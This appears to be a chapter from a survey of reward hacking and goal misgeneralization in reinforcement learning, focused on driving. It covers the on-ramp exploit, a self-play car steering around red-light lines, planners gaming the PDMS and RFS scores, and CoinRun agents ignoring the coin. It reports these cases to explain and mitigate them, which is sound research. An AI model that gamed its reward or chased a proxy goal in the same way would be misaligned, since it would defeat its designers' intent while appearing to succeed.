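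Setting the final potential to zero would also fix the CARLA reward in the previous section, which let a crashed car keep its points for progress. If the designer uses distance covered as a potential instead, the car still gains points as it drives but loses them all at the last step, whether it crashes or reaches the destination. Reaching the destination therefore needs a separate reward. If the final potential isn't set to zero, a car that crashes halfway again keeps its points for progress.

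Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward carries this guarantee in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this is true even when the guarantee only has to cover a much smaller set of environments.

In practice, the shaping speeds up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. Later experience can correct these estimates. The ideal potential would be the true long-run value of each situation, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. Klassen describes a rougher potential for a grid world in which 80% of moves succeed. It is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

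According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have nevertheless relied on simpler reward shaping that can change which policy is best.

Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to shaping that was not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, hitting a target would raise the potential and the target's reappearance would lower it again, so a lap of the lagoon would earn no net reward. But the targets were the boat's only source of reward, so converting them would leave it nothing to learn from until someone added a reward for finishing the race. Potential-based shaping prevents extra rewards from changing which behaviour is best under the original reward, but it cannot correct an original reward that is a poor measure of what people want.

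### Faster traffic with cars stuck on the ramp

A city that wants shorter journeys might reward a traffic controller for high average speed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens to such proxy rewards as the agent becomes more capable. In their main traffic task, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the acceleration of a few of the cars. It receives only the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when close to the car in front.

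In a highway-merging task, the true objective was a short average commute with gentle acceleration. The proxy reward used average speed instead of commute time. Small neural networks trained on the proxy merged the cars they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

When the reward is the average speed of all cars, a car can get a higher reward by stopping on the ramp than by merging. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 22 metres per second, the average is 22. If it stays stopped and the others keep going at 25, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8, even though the ramp car never reaches its destination.

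The switch from merging to stopping came abruptly as the networks grew, a kind of change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They tested nine flawed rewards across four simulations, covering traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine lowered the true reward, four of them through a sudden change. Three of those four were traffic rewards: one measured average speed, one measured speed only near the merge, and one penalized lane changes too little. A fourth traffic reward, which penalized acceleration too little, did no harm, so a flawed reward does not always lead to bad driving.

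Besides varying network size, Pan and colleagues varied how precisely the agent could act by rounding the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A developer who tests a reward on an agent with a small network or coarse control could therefore see good behaviour and get no warning of how a more capable agent will behave with the same reward.

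They also tried to detect the bad policies automatically, by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a small, trusted network. For the average-speed task they had 23 policies, seven of them bad. The three detectors rated a random bad policy as more suspect than a random good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a second road layout, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one, the best detectors reached 89%, but on only 12 policies. No detector was reliable on every task.

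### Keeping the agent near ordinary driving

Average speed seems a sensible proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this observation to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a base policy, which in the traffic task imitates ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

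In the merge task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and the true reward under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation, the only negative one in their study, but they measured it on drives by the agents they were training. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on who is driving. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so their driving doesn't show that average speed can be high there even when commutes are long.

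Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the agent for spending its time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Training maximizes

J(π, proxy) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

J is the policy's expected return under the proxy. μ is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, and χ² measures how much two such distributions differ. χ² grows very quickly when the agent does something the base policy hardly ever does. If the agent spends half its time stopped on the ramp and the human-like base policy spends a tenth of its time there, χ² is about 1.8. If the base policy spends only a thousandth of its time there, χ² is about 250. The weight λ is smaller when the proxy and the true reward correlate more closely.

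The true reward in the traffic task is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. The human-like base policy scored −2,280. An agent trained on the flawed reward, average speed, scored −57,380 without the penalty, about 25 times worse than the base policy. With the penalty, it scored −1,150. An agent trained directly on the true reward scored −930, so the penalized agent achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over the base policy. A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions the agent and the base policy would choose in the same situation, did nearly as well in traffic, at −1,290. It failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic simulations, where small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome.

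These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot choose the strength this way, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that the penalized agents still visited situations that the base policy had never reached. The program that estimates χ² had been trained too little to detect these situations, and training it longer reduced such visits.

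One method considers all the true reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy reward. An inner training step finds the one under which the current policy would perform worst, and an outer step improves the policy under that function. In a traffic task, the resulting policies had a higher and steadier average reward over a wide range of possible true rewards. The designer still has to guess the correlation, because it cannot be determined from the proxy.

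Designers can also repair the reward instead of restraining the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons between pairs of drives. One drive in each pair comes from the agent trained on the current reward and the other from a reference policy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse drive over raising that of the better one, since most loopholes come from rewarding something too highly. In the traffic simulation, the repaired reward led to better driving than the reference policy's. The method's lead over rival methods was statistically significant in the other three simulations but not in this one. The comparisons also came from a program with access to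 the true reward, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge the drives.

All three studies use the merging task that Pan and colleagues had already shown to be exploitable, so they offer good evidence that a penalty or correction can suppress a known exploit, but weaker evidence about undiscovered ones. Their methods also depend on a reference driver. For cars, imitation learning can supply one, as in Lu and colleagues' training formula, but pure self-play provides no human-like driver to stay close to.

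### Around the red light in Tartu

Sisask et al., whose reward for crashes appeared in the previous section, trained driving policies entirely by self-play at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They hope to eventually run such a policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode places 32 vehicles in a 200 m by 200 m area, along with parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The policies receive exact positions instead of camera images. The team trained two small networks, each with about 600,000 parameters, for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The network that drove better, a Transformer, trained on 57 years of simulated driving.

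For the tests, Sisask et al. set the reward's variable weights to their highest values:

| Event | Reward in the test setting |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road | −1, and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Crossing a red stop line | −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per step |
| Driving against the direction of the lane | up to −0.025 per step |
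| Straying from the lane centre | about −0.0025 per step for each metre |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or faster | up to +0.00025 per step |

A step lasts a tenth of a second. The reward contains nothing about stop signs, giving way or letting pedestrians cross.

In tests in the CARLA simulator, the Transformer sometimes ran red lights without being penalised for it. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line on the road, and a car loses points if it touches the line while it is red. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the Transformer could avoid it by pulling into the oncoming lane, passing the end of the line and swinging back into the junction.

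The other terms in the table discourage the detour only weakly. Two seconds of driving straight against the traffic would reduce the reward by at most about 0.5, half the penalty for crossing the line. Drawing the line across the whole road would wrongly penalize cars leaving the junction in the opposite direction as well.

Sisask et al. reviewed 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA and judged that about 16% were detours of this kind. In the rest, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. The training simulator penalizes a car only if some part of it is on the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Training never penalized the policy for being in that position, so it had no incentive to speed up or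 wait. Counting every violation as reward hacking would therefore overstate the problem about sixfold.

The evidence that the reward caused the detours is good but incomplete. The cars' route closely matches the gap in the penalty, but Sisask et al. did not compare the return from a detour with the return from waiting for green, or retrain the policy with the gap closed to see whether the detours stopped.

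The Tartu team modelled its system on GIGAFLOW, a 2025 self-play project whose traffic-light reward was, as far as the team can tell, very similar. Yet on one set of CARLA routes, the Tartu Transformer's red-light violation rate was more than a hundred times GIGAFLOW's. GIGAFLOW's network was about ten times larger, so the pattern Pan and colleagues found in traffic would suggest that GIGAFLOW should exploit its reward more. But GIGAFLOW also trained on CARLA's own maps and with a different mix of traffic lights, and its reward may have differed in details that its published description leaves unclear. The cause of the gap is unknown, but any of these differences might explain it.

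The results for the two Tartu networks point weakly in the other direction. On all three CARLA benchmarks, the Transformer completed more of its routes than the second network but also had a higher rate of red-light violations. This resembles a more capable agent exploiting its reward more, but most of the Transformer's violations were not detours, and Sisask et al. did not sort the other network's violations by cause.

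### Rules that the reward left out

The policies also ignored stop signs, but this was not an exploit. The Tartu map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common in the city, Sisask et al. treated every such line as a place to give way and chose not to penalize cars for driving over it. In terms of the audit by Knox and colleagues, running a stop sign is an outcome missing from the reward.

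The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or the car had no need to interact with anyone. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the required place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty had taught the policy to avoid other cars most of the time, which is only part of obeying a stop sign.

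A more controlled test shows that the stop lines had little effect. Sisask et al. set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy and ran all 63 again, the behaviour changed in only one. Something other than the line determined which car went first. This avoided collisions when the same policy drove both cars, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

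Results at crosswalks were also mixed. In 64 tests with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39%. In the same tests with the pedestrian already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, and the reward provided no incentive to stop instead.

The car developed some conventional behaviour without a rule for it. In 128 tests that started it in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once, but it changed lanes very late before left turns, just one to three seconds ahead.

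Sisask et al. propose closing the gap at traffic lights with an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car used to get there. The penalty would have to depend on when the car entered, or it would also apply to a car that entered lawfully and was still crossing when the light changed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a stiffer punishment in another self-play system, in which a car that runs a red light stops immediately and becomes an obstacle for the others. This removes any benefit from an offence the simulator detects, but it does not deter a detour that the simulator misses.

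The Tartu team also suggests longer training and larger networks. These may well reduce ordinary driving errors, such as clipping the edge of the road, but they probably wouldn't stop the detour, because a more skilful driver could take it more safely. Agents can exploit errors in the simulator as well as in the reward. Some of the Atari agents in Pan and colleagues' study used a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level, and a later section describes robots that learned to slide along simulated walls.

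Sisask et al. propose penalizing a car for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Giving way at a stop line is harder to put into a formula, because a car may drive on after correctly seeing that the road is clear, or stop for a reason other than giving way. The team has not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way, so it suggests combining self-play with recordings of human drivers, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does.

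## Benchmark scores and human ratings used as rewards

Other parts of good driving besides giving way are also hard to put into a formula, and many developers no longer write the whole reward themselves. When they apply reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained planner (a policy that outputs a path for the next few seconds), they use a score that researchers designed for comparing planners as the reward.

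Such a score is convenient because a program can compute it for any path, including paths that no human drove. Public leaderboards also rank planners by it. In a 2025 competition run by Waymo, a planner called Poutine used the competition's score as its reward and reached 7.99 out of 10. A similar planner, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path and reached 7.56. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *WOD-E2E* that reinforcement learning helped Poutine much more than AutoVLA. They attribute this mainly to the choice of reward, although the two planners had also learned from different recordings.

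A score may stop distinguishing good planners from bad once planners train on it, as happened with average speed in the merging task. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by comparing versions of published planners from before and after reinforcement learning.

### The NAVSIM planning score

Most of those planners used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner receives one moment of a recording and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller steers the car along that path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which *S2Planner* (2026) writes out as

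PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP measures progress along the route, TTC checks that the car is never about to collide, and C measures comfort. The benchmark averages the result over 12,146 test scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026).

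The multiplication fixes the worst fault in the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited. A plan that hits another car scores 0 however far it gets, while a plan that stays put on a clear road still scores 7/12, or 0.58. But the score can still reward risk-taking. A cautious plan with 0.8 for progress and full marks elsewhere scores 11/12, and a bolder one with full progress scores 1 if it doesn't crash. The bolder policy therefore has the higher average as long as it crashes in fewer than one in twelve of the four-second scenes.

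PDMS also has no term for traffic lights, and it gives driving direction a weight of zero. To test the effect of ignoring direction, Zhu and colleagues shifted paths sideways without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both stayed on the road and hit nothing. The shifted paths ran against the traffic for 8.8 metres on average, yet the mean scores differed by only 0.00002. If direction had been one of the multiplying terms, they would have differed by about 0.8.

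Comfort is in the formula but has little effect, because it is pass-or-fail and planners failed it in only 0.14% of cases. The controller also smooths jerky plans before the comfort check. Reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans of one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's average peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues measured these changes between the imitation-trained version of each planner and the version after reinforcement learning:

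| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

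Both sizes of ReCogDrive were trained on PDMS, and both got worse on every measure in the table that PDMS leaves out. Qwen-Drive's reward also favoured staying near the human's path, which may be why its scores fell less. NoRD was also trained on PDMS but improved in every column. Its imitation-trained version was weak, so it had more room to improve. NoRD can also choose only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which limits how odd its plans can become.

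A four-second test of one plan also does not measure what happens when the car keeps replanning. In a closed-loop test with a new plan every half second, reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.580 to 0.798 when the simulated controller followed the plans. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered the score from 0.688 to 0.452. Qwen-Drive's score also rose in the first setup and fell in the second, while NoRD's rose in both. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) traces a similar failure to an offset in the planned path, which the car repeats at every replan. A planner trained on a reward for single plans succeeded in 78.1% of closed-loop tests. Feeding the car's resulting position back to the planner during training raised that to 95.2%.

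The second version of NAVSIM closes some of these gaps. Its extended score includes driving-direction and traffic-light compliance as multipliers, and adds lane keeping and further comfort checks. Under the extended score, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrinks from 0.042 to 0.019. However, *CLOVER* (2026) describes a filter that cancels any penalty the human driver in the recording also incurred. This is fair when the human had to cross a line to pass a stopped lorry, but it also lets a planner break a rule without penalty wherever the human did.

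Planners tend to improve at whatever the reward includes. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner on parts of the extended score, without human demonstrations. The planner scored 72.0 out of 100 with the safety terms alone, 82.4 with progress added, and 85.3 with comfort added. *HAD* (2026) keeps the separate measures apart during training, on the grounds that a single total may lead to reward hacking. This gives more detailed feedback, but it doesn't add anything the score leaves out. *DriveReward* (2026) replaces the formula with a learned model that predicts PDMS, and still finds a gap between training on the prediction and training on the real score.

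### Progress first, safety second

Training a planner to maximize PDMS can lower its PDMS. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) used PDMS as the driving reward for AutoDrive-P3, a planner first trained by imitation. Progress rose quickly, but collisions and departures from the road also increased, and PDMS fell below its starting value. They explain that progress is the easiest term to improve and carries 5/12 of the weight.

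The training method, GRPO, may have contributed. It divides the difference between each attempt's score and the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If two attempts at a quiet scene score 0.90 and 0.92 because one gets slightly further, training pushes them apart as strongly as two attempts at another scene that score 0 and 0.9 because one crashes. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

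They also tried a reward made up of the two safety terms and closeness to the point where the human driver ended up. The planner stayed safe but made progress only slowly. Their method, run-then-walk, uses the two rewards in sequence. The "run" stage trains on PDMS. The "walk" stage starts from the resulting planner and replaces PDMS with

R = 0 if NC or DAC is 0; otherwise R = NC + DAC + E

E is 1 when the plan ends near the human's endpoint, and decreases in steps as the distance grows. A plan that passes both safety checks earns at least 1.5, so extra progress can never make up for failing a check. The walk stage also penalizes the planner for moving away from the run-stage policy, which keeps it from returning to its earlier caution.

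AutoDrive-P3 reached a PDMS of 91.8 out of 100 this way, compared with 90.2 under its original training, and needed 5 passes through the data instead of 10. The gain came from progress, which rose from 83.7 to 88.9, above the human drivers' 87.5. The collision score fell from 98.9 to 98.6, the road-area score from 97.7 to 97.3 and the time-to-collision score from 96.6 to 95.5. With ReCogDrive, progress fell slightly while the safety scores rose, and PDMS went from 90.6 to 91.0. PDMS rose in both cases, so the total alone does not show whether progress or safety improved.

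Changing the order of training does not address what PDMS does not measure. The extended score checks whether successive plans call for similar motion, and on this check ReCogDrive scored 26.8 before and 29.8 after, while human drivers score 90.1.

### Waymo's rater feedback score

Xu and colleagues at Waymo argue that PDMS suits ordinary traffic better than emergencies. Checking for collisions requires the position of every road user, which is impractical to obtain for a flock of birds. PDMS also heavily penalizes leaving the road, although that is sometimes the right way to avoid a crash. Waymo therefore collected 4,021 recordings of rare situations and asked trained raters to judge possible paths. In each rated scene, the raters scored three five-second paths from 0 to 10.

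The rater feedback score (RFS) measures how close a new plan comes to those paths. It compares positions at 3 and 5 seconds and draws a box around each rated path at both times. At higher speeds the box extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres ahead and behind at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At low speeds it is half that size. The score against one rated path is

rating × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

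where e is the sideways or lengthwise error, whichever is the larger fraction of its limit. Inside the box the plan gets the full rating. If it is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, with a limit of 1 metre, it gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. RFS takes the best result among the three paths at each time, averages the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

The formula does not account for collisions. A plan 80 centimetres to one side of a perfect path gets a perfect score, even if the rated path passed a cyclist by half a metre. The minimum score of 4 also limits the penalty for a crash. A policy that scores 10 in two scenes out of three and crashes in the third averages at least 8, no worse than a policy that always follows a path rated 8.

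### Two loopholes and 338 training scenes

Lu and colleagues used RFS as the reward for DIAL, the Li Auto research method that makes a planner try several intentions in each scene. They identified two ways a policy could exploit the score. First, RFS evaluates the path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path between those points doesn't affect the score. Second, RFS uses the best match, so a policy can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy in each training scene without learning anything that carries over to new scenes.

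For the first loophole, they check the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds during training. For the second, they replace the best match with a weighted average over the rated paths:

R = Σ wₚ yₚ dₚ, with wₚ = exp(τyₚ) / Σ exp(τy)

Here yₚ is the rating of path p, and dₚ is the closeness factor from the RFS formula, which is 1 inside the box and shrinks outside it. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high ratings, and 0.3 worked best. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy cannot change them by moving.

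For example, ratings of 9, 8 and 4 give weights of 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. A plan that matches only the first path earns 4.6, one that matches only the second earns 3.0, and one inside the boxes of both earns 7.6, so the average favours plans close to several good paths.

That preference could open a new loophole. Suppose two paths rated 10 pass an obstacle on opposite sides, 2.5 metres apart, and the sideways limit is 1 metre. Under the weighted average, following either path earns about 5.2, while driving between them into the obstacle earns 5.6. Under the original best-match rule, following either path earns 10 and hitting the obstacle earns 5.6. Lu and colleagues do not report such a case, and they test with the original rule, so the higher test scores suggest that it is rare.

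The weighted average produced most of the measured improvement. On scenes held out from training, the best score was 7.990 with neither repair, 7.965 with the extra time points alone, 8.147 with the weighted average alone, and 8.211 with both at the best setting of τ. However, the score covers only the points at 3 and 5 seconds, so it would not reflect any improvement at 1, 2 or 4 seconds.

Neither repair solves the shortage of rated scenes. Waymo has published ratings only for its validation scenes, and Lu and colleagues had 438 of them, 338 for training and 100 held out. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) worked with 478 rated frames and trained on 120. Lu and colleagues first trained five planners by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning with an RFS reward:

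| Planner | All rated scenes, including training | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| WAM-Flow | 5.757 → 6.111 | 5.547 → 5.634 |
| Curious-VLA | 5.827 → 7.157 | 5.808 → 5.954 |
| AutoVLA | 6.809 → 6.780 | 6.744 → 6.787 |
| ReCogDrive | 7.244 → 7.543 | 7.399 → 7.714 |
| DIAL | 7.369 → 8.631 | 7.696 → 8.211 |

Curious-VLA is the clearest case of overfitting. With every scene weighted equally, its score rose by about 1.7 points on the training scenes and by 0.15 on held-out scenes. DIAL also overfitted, gaining about 1.5 points on the training scenes and 0.5 on held-out scenes. ReCogDrive gained about 0.3 on both, so a small training set does not always produce a gap between the two.

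Even the held-out figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues picked the version of each planner that did best on those 100 scenes. NAVSIM's first version makes the same practice more likely, because it has no official validation set and developers must make their own from the training scenes.

In one variant of DIAL, every attempt at a scene followed the single intention that the planner predicted. The variant's training score kept rising, to 8.156, while its held-out score fell. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, but the two curves establish only overfitting. Showing reward hacking as well would require examining the high-scoring plans and finding bad driving in them.

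### Correcting a reward with comparisons

Ratings can also correct a reward that a designer has already written. Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on the blocked on-ramp, does this in rounds. Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the designer's own. In the traffic task, the method then pairs each of 19 drives by that policy with each of 19 drives by the reference policy, and a rater judges all 361 pairs.

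Next, a neural network learns a correction g, which the method adds to the proxy reward at every step. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(a)² + g(b)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(better)²]

L_pref is small when the corrected returns predict the raters' choices. The second term penalizes any correction to pairs a and b that the proxy already ranked correctly. The third penalizes changes to the better drive in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so the correction applies mainly to the worse one. The next round uses the corrected reward, and λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the proxy ranks more pairs correctly.

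In the on-ramp example from the previous section, the average speed was 23.8 metres per second when the car stopped on the ramp and 22 when it merged. Raters would prefer the drive with the merge. A correction of −2 for each step with a car stopped on the ramp lowers the reward for stopping to 21.8, below the unchanged reward of 22 for merging.

On the traffic task, learning a reward from comparisons alone worked about as well as this repair. The repair method also fixed a second faulty traffic reward, which lacked a speed term, after one round of comparisons. New policies trained for longer on the repaired traffic reward did as well or better. In the insulin simulation, longer training eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired reward can still contain errors that more training exposes.

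### What raters fix and what they get wrong

Raters can accept several different manoeuvres in one scene, and they can judge manoeuvres that no one has written a rule for, such as a swerve around a falling scooter. They can tell that a blocked ramp is bad without anyone choosing weights for speed and delay. But they judge only the paths they are shown. For each Waymo scene, a model proposes up to 64 paths, software narrows these to about a dozen, and the raters choose three. A planner that finds a good fourth option may get the minimum score of 4, the same as one that turns the wrong way.

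The grading scheme is also a reward function with its own weights. Each path starts at 10 and loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. One safety fault thus lowers the score as much as two inefficiencies, though raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. Raters can also see what the other road users did next, so a path that relied on luck may look safe.

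Comparisons also introduce errors, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could measure some of them because their rater was a program. In a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes, they doubled the noise in the rater's choices, so its accuracy on a pair it would have judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%. The repaired reward then produced worse policies.

More comparisons do not necessarily help, because a comparison shows which drive was better but not why. In the same grid world, the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. A reward learned from 1,800 comparisons alone gave points for every moment spent at a plant, because the preferred runs had visited more plants. The agent stayed at one plant and collected points, much as the simulated bicycle had circled its starting point. Reward repair avoided this mistake when it started from the designer's flawed reward, but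 it never reached near-optimal performance when it started from a random one.

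## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward ranks every training drive correctly, like the car in the first section that follows the car ahead instead of its route. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games with a correct reward, then changed the levels and watched where the agents went.

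They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Goal misgeneralization can arise only if two conditions hold. First, the training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the environment changes, since otherwise it tends to memorise a sequence of moves. Second, a proxy, such as "go right", must coincide with the reward in training but differ from it later. Even then, the failure is not certain, since the outcome also depends on which goal is easier to learn. The proxy is often easier because it depends on simpler features or gives the agent feedback more often.

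### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method, on program-generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. In test levels with the coin in a random place, they still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

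Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The size of this effect is surprising because an agent that always ran right and missed every displaced coin would lose at most 0.2 of the 10 available points per level on average. That difference was enough to change what the agent learned, though a developer looking only at the training score would hardly notice it.

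The second game was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and in test mazes the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept going to the corner until the region was quite large. This result probably differs from CoinRun's because a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of the level, while an agent that heads for the corner of the maze still ends up near the cheese.

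In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice is consistent with the training reward, because the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In one game, an agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest took one key to open. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

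Langosco and colleagues also compared the actor and critic networks inside the CoinRun agent. The critic predicted high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so a developer who inferred the policy's goal from the critic's predictions would have been wrong.

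### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

To make their definition testable, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path τ through a small grid. One treats the path as the work of an agent heading for some square, and the other as the work of a "device", a fixed rule that assigns a move to each position without any goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

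The first sum runs over all possible reward functions R, one for each square, and the second over all devices d. The weights η are the prior plausibilities of each reward function and device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
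|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after its own starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The path to the old position is about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, while the stuck policy looks more like a device. The test works here because the only possible goals are squares on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in a large environment it is hard to decide which goals to consider, and the sums quickly become too big to compute.

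Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little extra tuning. If it isn't, they would call the failure one of capability. Their definition covers any learning method, including imitation, whereas Langosco and colleagues' definition applies only to reinforcement learning.

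One of their examples resembles the car that follows the car ahead. An agent trained by reinforcement learning had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a second bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the negative reward for each mistake. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1, so the agent that followed the wrong bot did worse than an agent that could not navigate would have.

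Short training episodes can have the same effect. In a grid world with apples to collect and monsters to avoid, Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it missed apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

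### More information and worse driving

The driving evidence comes mostly from policies trained by imitation and concerns causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings that show the light can predict braking almost perfectly from it, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

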